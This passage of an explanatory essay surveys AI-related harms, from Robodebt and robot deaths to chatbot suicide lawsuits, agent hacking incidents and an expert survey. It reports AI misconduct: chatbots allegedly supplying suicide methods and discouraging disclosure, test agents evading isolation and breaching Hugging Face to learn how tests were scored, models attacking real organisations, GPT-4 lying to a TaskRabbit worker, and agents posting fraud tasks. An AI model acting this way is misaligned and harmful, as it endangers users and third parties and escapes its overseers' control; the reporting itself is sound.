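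Official opinion of the scheme became harsher as more evidence came out. In 2021 Murphy was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. In 2023 the royal commission, led by Catherine Holmes, accused officials of dishonesty and of colluding to hide the scheme's illegality. The plaintiffs used evidence from the inquiry to appeal against the first settlement, which had provided A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts.

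The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The settlement provides another A$475 million in compensation, or up to A$548.5 million with legal and administrative costs. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. According to the Department of Social Services, the lawyers expect to begin payments before the end of 2026. That is about seven years after the government stopped relying on averaging.

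### Whether Robodebt was an AI failure

TRT World blames a "faulty automated algorithm". That is accurate, since any fixed procedure is an algorithm, but the main step in this one was dividing a number by 26. The calculation didn't learn from data or predict anything, and a clerk with a calculator could have produced the same false debts more slowly.

Robodebt counts as an AI failure only if "AI" means automated decisions in general, so it is not evidence that machine learning is dangerous. Better AI might not have fixed it either, because entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, and even a more accurate method could only have estimated that from annual income. The government needed payslips or bank records, and it had shifted the work of finding them onto the people it accused.

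The scheme is instead strong evidence that a program's authority and the number of cases it handles can matter more than its intelligence. A government could make the same mistake with a sophisticated model if it treated the output as proof and left people to disprove it. The Dutch scandal is an intermediate case, because a learning model helped decide whom to investigate, while officials and judges decided how severely to treat them. The health-care case is the only one in which the main fault lay in what a trained model predicted.

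The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, has warned of a similar weakness in a newer Australian tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The Centre says the tool often underestimates their needs and that assessors may not correct its errors, according to Tin Tức's Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

### Deaths around industrial robots

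The first known death caused by a robot happened on 25 January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the automatic retrieval system wasn't working properly. One of its moving arms struck him from behind and killed him. The machine went on working for about half an hour before anyone found him. A jury later ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million.

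Layne (2023), of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched official records of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. The United States recorded 5,147 workplace deaths from all causes in 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the cases. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

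These machines ran as programmed, and people died because they were within reach. Fences and switches that cut the power when a gate opens prevent many such accidents, but workers often have to go inside to make repairs. A US safety record from 2019, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, describes a worker who entered a machine to fix a laser and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the worker, who needed hospital treatment.

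Smarter software could make some of these accidents less likely, for example by detecting a person inside the fence, but it would also encourage companies to remove the fence. The low death toll is weak evidence of how safe robots are when they move freely among people, because for most of those years industry relied on keeping robots and people apart.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the car's decisions from its data and published its findings in 2019.

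| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software changed its classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 seconds | It identified an imminent collision and began a one-second pause before acting |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
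| 0.02 seconds | The operator took hold of the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause to avoid braking hard for false alarms, assuming the operator would take over in a real emergency. They had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other.

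The operator had been looking at a phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

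The crash is an especially clear example of a perception error causing a death. It involved no language model, misunderstood instruction or conflict between the car's goal and its owner's. Like the Dutch authorities, Uber relied on a human check that was much weaker in practice than on paper.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

One death is too little evidence to judge whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In a study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) examined crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's taxis without a human at the wheel, and compared them with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving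 cyclists.

Most of the researchers work for Waymo, though the paper was peer reviewed and the company publishes much of its crash data. Comparing the taxis fairly with human drivers is difficult because companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report many minor crashes to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. A raw count would make human drivers look safer than they are, so the researchers corrected for unreported injuries. They also adjusted for where the taxis drove, because city streets and motorways have different risks.

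The data covered too few miles to show whether the taxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. About 1.26 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary driving would lead to about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would often cover that distance without killing anyone.

Averages also hide mistakes that people would rarely make. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise didn't at first give regulators a full account of the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permit, and the company recalled 950 cars for a software update.

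A fleet of cars that share software can repeat the same error. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. Nobody was hurt. Shared software also has an advantage, since a successful update improves every car at once.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

The humanoid incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 were minor and involved machines under remote control. In August, a robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing lay on the floor thrashing its arms and legs while staff tried to stop it. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) says the robot had reportedly lost contact with its remote controller, and attributes its movements to a technical fault rather than any independent decision.

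On 7 September, a humanoid robot being tested in the Chinese city of Shaoxing kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt, according to Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026). The developers suspected either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) adds that the robot came from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and was supposed to imitate human movements.

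Neither report contains any evidence that the robot was resisting shutdown in Omohundro's sense, although the video looks like a robot disarming the person who could switch it off. To resist shutdown in that sense, the robot would have to represent what the controller does and choose the kick for that reason. A leg that moves at the wrong moment could hit whatever is in front of it. Both incidents are better evidence for Brooks's advice to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid.

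They also show that remote control is an unreliable safeguard if losing the connection can set off the dangerous movement. An emergency stop has to work without that connection. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the research concerned physical safety, and much less of it covered cybersecurity or standards.

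### Comparing the two kinds of harm

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier makes decisions about a million people a year and wrongs 2% of them, or 20,000 people. Suppose also that a company has 1,000 robots that each run for 2,000 hours a year, or two million hours in total. If the robots seriously injure someone once per million hours, they cause two serious injuries a year.

The classifier's errors are 10,000 times as common as the injuries, but how much harm they do depends on what the classifier is deciding. The two injuries are clearly worse than 20,000 badly chosen adverts. But if the decisions concern debts or medical care, and one bad decision in 100 leads to something as grave as losing a home, the classifier seriously harms 200 people.

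The classifier's reach is also much easier to increase. Scoring another million people costs very little, while causing 20,000 injuries at the assumed rate would take ten million robots. One forecast is that manufacturers will ship 500,000 humanoids in 2030, which would cause 1,000 injuries a year at that rate. But these figures depend on the injury rate staying constant. If a bad update made the original 1,000 robots a hundred times as dangerous for one 40-hour week, they would injure about four people, twice as many as they would normally injure in a year.

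| | Decision software | Robots and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Ranges from a small inconvenience to ruin or missed treatment | Often immediate injury, sometimes death |
| Visibility | Victims may not know that software was involved, or that they lost anything | Usually obvious to anyone nearby |
| Reversibility | Money can be refunded, but lost years and missed care can't | Machines can be repaired, but many injuries are permanent |
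| Who notices | Victims, caseworkers, journalists, or researchers with access to the data | Witnesses, employers, police and safety investigators |

Institutions responded differently largely because some harms were easier to see than others. Investigators began work on the Uber crash within a day or so, and the company immediately stopped its tests on public roads. The health-care score stayed in use for years because patients who weren't offered extra nursing didn't see the healthier patients who got it, and finding the error required comparing thousands of records.

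But harm can continue even when the victims can see the error. Many people who received Robodebt letters knew they were wrong, but each person could show at most that their own debt was false. The government could correct that debt and keep sending letters to everyone else, so it took a court case about the method itself to stop the scheme.

The harms also differ in how far they can be reversed. Developers can change a score's target much faster than a fleet of machines can be replaced. In the health-care case, the new target removed most of the measured bias, but it did not help patients who had already gone without help. Money can also be refunded, as it was in Australia, though people who had borrowed or gone hungry to pay a false debt could not get those years back.

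### What incident records leave out

Whether a system has a body also affects which of its harms get recorded. A death at work produces an official report in most rich countries, but a wrong score from decision software may leave no trace outside the organisation that produced it. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed doing so, according to *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* in the Australian trade publication IDM. People are unlikely to report harm from a system they don't know exists. The commissioner's office recommended that agencies disclose all automation, including simple calculators, a requirement that would have covered Robodebt.

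Records of physical harm also have gaps. Layne found robot deaths by searching for keywords, so he would have missed any report that didn't mention a robot. The Machine Record's entry on the injured laser worker is based on a single official document, and the site couldn't establish where the accident happened. Minor injuries and near misses are even less likely to appear.

Most counts of harm also lack a measure of exposure, such as hours or miles. Nobody knows how many hours people spent near industrial robots between 1992 and 2017, so the risk per hour can't be calculated from the 41 deaths. It's also impossible to tell from two viral videos whether humanoids became more dangerous in 2026, because the number in use was growing fast. Driverless taxis are an exception because companies record every mile.

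The cause of a harm is often unclear, even in well-studied cases. Statistics Netherlands found that child protection authorities had removed more than 2,000 children from families caught up in the benefits scandal. But when it compared those families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made removal more likely. Families already in difficulty may have been more likely both to be inspected for fraud and to lose their children. Critics answered that the method could have missed effects in individual families. Attributing every removal to the software in an incident database would overstate the harm, though it might be understated if they were all left out.

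### Whether lesser harms could add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues against treating these recorded harms as a separate subject from human extinction, which people who worry mainly about extinction could do without disputing the records. She distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which an advanced system does something sudden and irreversible, from an "accumulative" one, in which a long series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

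She lists six kinds of social risk that could contribute: systems and owners that nobody can hold to account, biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic or environmental stability. Each might be survivable alone. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem insignificant individually but together change the climate. On this view, a biased health score and a false debt notice are part of the same problem as extinction, because both could weaken the institutions people would need in a crisis.

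*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, breaks a similar argument into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second is that those harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For example, disinformation that lowers trust in doctors might do limited harm in a normal year but cost many lives if someone released a dangerous virus and people refused a vaccine. The third is that the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

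Bales assumes that no AI system tries to conquer the world and that no single actor dominates it, so his scenario doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. But he also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the military and research. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that today's loan classifiers and welfare systems could bring down civilisation by themselves.

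The main objection is that nobody has shown that scandals like these lead to collapse. Robodebt and the Dutch affair support the claim that automated decisions can cause serious harm. *Accountability and justice* reports that Robodebt made many people less willing to trust or use government services. That distrust could be an early sign of one harm worsening another, but no study has shown that it made a later crisis worse. In both countries the courts, the press and parliament eventually forced the government to stop and pay compensation. The Dutch cabinet resigned two months before a scheduled election, and the state continued to function.

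Bales largely accepts this limit. He says he aims to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study, much as NASA examines ways a mission could fail without claiming that it will. He also deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as by improving defences against cyberattacks. His paper can't be used to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

The comparison with climate change depends on how long the damage lasts. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so emissions build up, but institutions can recover between shocks. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 5 a year to AI-related harms and regains 5 through reforms. Its resilience stays at 100. If the losses rise to 10 a year and reforms still restore only 5, it reaches zero in 20 years. The accumulative argument holds only if damage outpaces repair for a long time,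 and nobody has measured either rate.

However, the absence of a collapse so far is only weak evidence against the argument. If the chance of collapse were 1% a year, a society would have about a 90% chance of getting through a decade. Past scandals also happened when AI made fewer decisions than it may in future. A government that depends on automated systems for most of its work might find them harder to switch off than Robodebt was.

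The disagreement affects how much priority to give narrow systems more than what to do about them. Independent audits, a right to appeal to someone who can overrule the software, and public lists of automated systems would have helped the people in these cases whether or not the harm they suffered was a step towards something worse. If Kasirzadeh is right, the same measures would also reduce existential risk, so money spent on them would not be a distraction from it.

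## Cases of harm from chatbots and software agents

The debt letters and test cars in those records involved systems built for one task. General-purpose models have a shorter record because few people used them before late 2022. Although none of the systems involved had a body, that record already includes deaths after long conversations with chatbots, break-ins to companies' computer systems and, more recently, software agents advertising for people to do tasks for them.

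### Deaths after long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. He died by suicide in April 2025, and that August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January 2025 gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from telling his parents and helped him draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended such conversations, and that nobody acted when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages.

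OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, also found information elsewhere, and misled the chatbot about why he was asking. By its count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a company statement attributing the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Both sides rely on the same chat logs, so they disagree more about whether ChatGPT's responses changed what he did than about what it wrote.

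The case is still pending. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with others, 13 cases in all, so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August a second judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

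Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the service's owner, Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

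### Why cause is hard to prove

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that suggested suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. A similar share seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and about 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups may overlap. The estimates don't measure whether talking to ChatGPT makes a crisis better or worse.

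With so many users, some would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among 800 million users, that rate would mean about 72,000 deaths a year, and many of the dead would leave chat logs behind. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many. The lawsuits would look much the same either way, because prevented deaths don't lead to any.

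A court considers one person, which avoids the problem of averages, but it is hard to establish what that person would have done without the chatbot. The logs can't show this, though they preserve what the chatbot wrote, often to the minute. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, is suing OpenAI. If their account is right, one of OpenAI's arguments in the Raine case would not apply here. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that he had no history of mental illness, according to his parents, and for nearly three years had asked ChatGPT mainly about things like homework, cameras and hiking. They allege that three months of conversations about philosophy then led him towards nihilism. They also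 say police named these conversations as a contributing factor.

More of the causal chain from a chatbot's words to a death can be checked in a case about medical advice. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports her parents' claim that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping the drug completely in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. A New York Times review of the chats found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose.

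A blood test found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest level doctors normally aim for. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her neurologist said he would never have considered reducing the dose. These facts support the family's case much more directly than a change of mood in a chat log would, but the case can still be disputed because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medication. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising emergencies. No court has ruled on the allegations.

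Better evidence could come from changes to the product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and researchers could compare how similar users fared before and after that date. They would need OpenAI's records and would have to account for everything else that changed at the same time.

### Chatbots and violence against others

One criminal court has found that a chatbot's words contributed to a crime. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on Replika, an app for creating AI friends, that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence before he reached her. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) notes that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason Chail acted. However, Chail was mentally ill and raised the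 plan himself. The judge made the finding when sentencing Chail, so it did not decide whether Replika's maker was liable.

More recent lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to killings. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut, after ChatGPT had apparently agreed with his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one suit over the deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling doesn't decide who is right.

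OpenAI is also contesting suits over two mass shootings. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the company asked a court to dismiss claims from victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. That month it also told a federal court in California, which is overseeing suits over a mass shooting in Canada, that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A company with that duty would have to act on what its monitoring finds, which the Raine family says OpenAI failed to do.

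Some of the alleged crimes are unproven. James Gates says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but Hindustan Times reports that prosecutors dropped the charges against her in April 2026 for lack of evidence. A tally that treats every lawsuit as an incident would still count his as an attempted murder.

The attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly accusing it of claiming without good reason that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The central question is then what the company told customers and what it knew, so the states may not have to prove what caused any one death. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

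### Agents that broke into other companies

The states' suits also describe agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. These claims rely on OpenAI's admissions about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, and moved to contain them. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

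METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In that respect the attack resembles the cheating METR had measured in GPT-5.6 Sol, except that it affected another company. The instrumental argument also predicts intermediate steps like breaking into a company to learn about a test, because the information could help the agents with their task.

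In June, METR was somewhat reassured by how visible Sol's misbehaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. A month later, the victim of the attack went public before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. This is a single case, but it weakens the assumption that a developer will be the first to know when its agents misbehave.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. The news agency Anadolu reported that three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Responsibility is harder to divide than in the Hugging Face case because Anthropic had set the tests up incorrectly. A model that is told to attack a practice target, and attacks a real one because of a configuration error, may be following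 its instructions against the wrong target. Agents that were supposed to work separately but organised a joint attack are better evidence of behaviour that nobody requested.

The distinction made little difference to the affected organisations. Software had breached their systems, although its developers had not intended to attack them. Both sets of incidents happened in hacking tests, where models receive tasks that ordinary customers seldom set, so they can't show how often an agent that books travel or writes reports would do the same. But agents are reaching many more people. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT, at the start of October.

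### Adverts for human hands

RentAHuman, a website founded by the software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched on 1 February 2026 to let AI agents hire people. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents search the listings, post paid tasks and release payment when the work is done. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that early tasks included collecting a parcel from a post office and holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it, and describes the site as probably a gimmick.

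For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 adverts that the site made public, covering roughly its first two weeks, on 20 February. They sorted the adverts by how each was posted. People using a browser post through the ordinary web pages. Programs can post through an API, an interface for requests from other software, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools.

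| How the advert reached the site | Adverts | Share of adverts | Applications | Places filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 204 | 67.3% | 21,393 | 1.1% |
| API | 52 | 17.2% | 4,906 | 0.4% |
| MCP | 47 | 15.5% | 3,654 | 0.3% |
| Total | 303 | 100% | 29,953 | 0.8% |

About a third of the adverts (99) came through channels built for software. A person can also use either channel directly, so this alone doesn't show that an AI system decided to post them. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 adverts, typically 28 seconds apart, and other accounts reused templates or told workers to send their results to an address that only a program could read. These patterns are good evidence that software sent the adverts, but weaker evidence that a model chose the tasks, since a simple script with a list of jobs would produce the same patterns.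 The workers could tell even less, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human.

The two researchers also independently labelled each advert as relevant to security or not, then compared their answers. They found six kinds of abuse, including creating fake accounts, impersonating someone in job interviews and inflating social media followings. The typical price was $25 per worker. But they sometimes applied the "security-relevant" label broadly. One advert with that label asked for someone to hand a man called David a cold drink outside a club in Barcelona, and another asked someone to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours. These errands were harmless, but the researchers worried about what such errands could become.

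Their statistics also need care. They report 24 disagreements and a kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers disagreed on 24 of 303 adverts, so they agreed on 92.1%. If each had flagged half the adverts, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.84, roughly the highest value possible with that many disagreements. If each flagged about a sixth, which is closer to their results, chance agreement would be about 72% and kappa about 0.7, which is still respectable but lower than they claim. Their six categories contain at most 35 adverts, but they count 51 as abusive when testing possible filters. They say that 14 adverts required someone to be in a particular place, but also that 8.3% did, which would be about 25. On either figure, most of the work needed no physical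 presence.

### How much work anyone did

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reported in March that the site had more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active tasks. Tani told Becher that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if each job went to a different person, fewer than 1% of registered workers had done one. The number of separate tasks may also be much smaller than the site's figures suggest. In February its homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", its word for tasks, and Mehta and Deshkumar found that the 303 adverts they studied had exactly that many places for workers.

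The study found little evidence of a busy market. Of 37 adverts marked "completed", 35 had no worker assigned. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did the task and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing. Becher adds that cutting his rate to $5 an hour didn't help, and that human founders were closely managing some of the supposedly independent agents to promote their own companies.

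People appear willing to work for software. The typical advert attracted 29 applications, but few employers followed through. People also applied for jobs that should have made them suspicious. One advert for creating accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and another, from an advertiser seeking someone to impersonate a job candidate, drew 72. Applying is free and some applications may have come from bots, so these figures don't prove that anyone would have committed the fraud. They do suggest that a hostile system could find candidates for small, dubious tasks without much difficulty.

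Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting abusive adverts, which caught 51 of them and wrongly flagged one other advert. They devised the rules after studying the same adverts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once advertisers learned to evade them. Still, the site apparently had no such filter, and in some of the adverts it would have stopped, advertisers openly requested a hundred fake accounts.

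### What hired helpers add to an agent

Krook, a legal researcher, argues that software that can hire people gains their physical abilities indirectly, since it can have them drive a car, move an object or check whether food smells bad. He thinks earlier writers were wrong to assume that physical crimes by AI would have to wait for better robots. He compares the agent to the mastermind in a heist film who gives each member of the gang only the part of the plan that member needs.

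Under the existing legal principle of innocent agency, a person who tricks someone into carrying drugs is guilty of the crime, while the unwitting courier may be innocent. If an AI system does the tricking, the courier may still be innocent, and the system can't be guilty because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap. The gap is widest when a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent chooses a criminal way of reaching it. If the user asked for the crime, the user is the obvious person to blame, provided investigators can find them.

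His argument is sound but incomplete. An agent needs money and an account to hire help through an ordinary site, and so far people have to supply both. A bank or a labour site can therefore stop an agent by blocking a card or asking who the customer is, without knowing anything about AI. A hired person can also refuse or call the police, and each extra errand gives the plan another chance to fail.

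Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center had the model ask a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that screens out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model falsely said it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The researchers had set the task and assisted the model, but the model came up with the lie itself.

The best-documented business run by a model is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month in 2025, in an experiment with Andon Labs, a version of Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It could also ask Andon Labs staff to do physical work, such as restocking the shelves, for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items below cost and customers easily talked it into discounts. At one point it told customers that it would deliver their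 orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Staff did the work Claude requested, but Andon Labs had agreed beforehand to provide them, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model could recruit and manage people without such an arrangement.

### The limits of talk, hacking and errands

These cases show that software without a body can affect the world. Even if every disputed lawsuit fails, agents have still broken into companies. The cases don't disprove the narrower claim that such software can't cause large-scale physical destruction. In the shootings, a person chose the victims and fired the gun. Hugging Face hosts models and data, so an intruder there can't shut down a power station or open a dam. The same skills might work against organisations that operate machinery, as they did when people used Stuxnet, but the July attack did not test that.

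Nearly all the systems involved were general-purpose models, and in most cases their breadth mattered. Habib's parents describe a conversation that moved from Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche, which a program built for homework questions could not have followed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed to know a lot about software and coordinate by messaging one another, neither of which a loan classifier could do.

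A chatbot with a narrow purpose can still produce a wide range of replies. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew Tessa, a chatbot built only to deliver a programme on body image, after a user reported that it was recommending calorie cuts. Tessa originally used scripted replies, which its designers could read in advance. The company running it later added generative AI, so by the time it gave the bad advice, its replies were no longer limited to a fixed list, although its purpose was the same.

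A truly narrow program might come closest to matching a general one when it hires people. One automated system in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample posted seven adverts asking people to telephone an organisation and send back what they learned. Filling in a template and collecting the answers requires neither a language model nor a plan. Simple software could send a stranger to an address in the same way, as long as a person had written the advert and paid for it.

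## How experts and lawmakers draw the line

A template that posts adverts and a group of agents that breaks into a company's computers are both software without a body, but few people would put them under the same rules. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers have given their views in surveys, and laws show what legislators could agree on.

### Two clusters of belief

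In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind experts' views on AI catastrophe. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field based nine statements on objections that researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews, and respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

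| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always switch off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
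| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who expected AIs to remain tools were more likely to trust the off switch and to think the risks overstated, a combination Field calls "AI as controllable tool". In the opposing combination, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect AIs to preserve themselves and to think researchers should be concerned. The clusters also correlated with how soon people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build it.

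Field found the clusters by correlating answers, so they are clusters of beliefs, and one person can hold beliefs from both. Among respondents, 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both, because the two figures add up to 120%. The two views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

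The survey's sample is small and partly self-selected. Only about one person in ten replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, and the published shares for each occupation fit a total of 86, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which would fit seven respondents. Their near-unanimous distrust of the off switch is therefore the opinion of a few people, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Even in a random sample of 100, a figure of 35% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

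### Two readings of the knowledge gap

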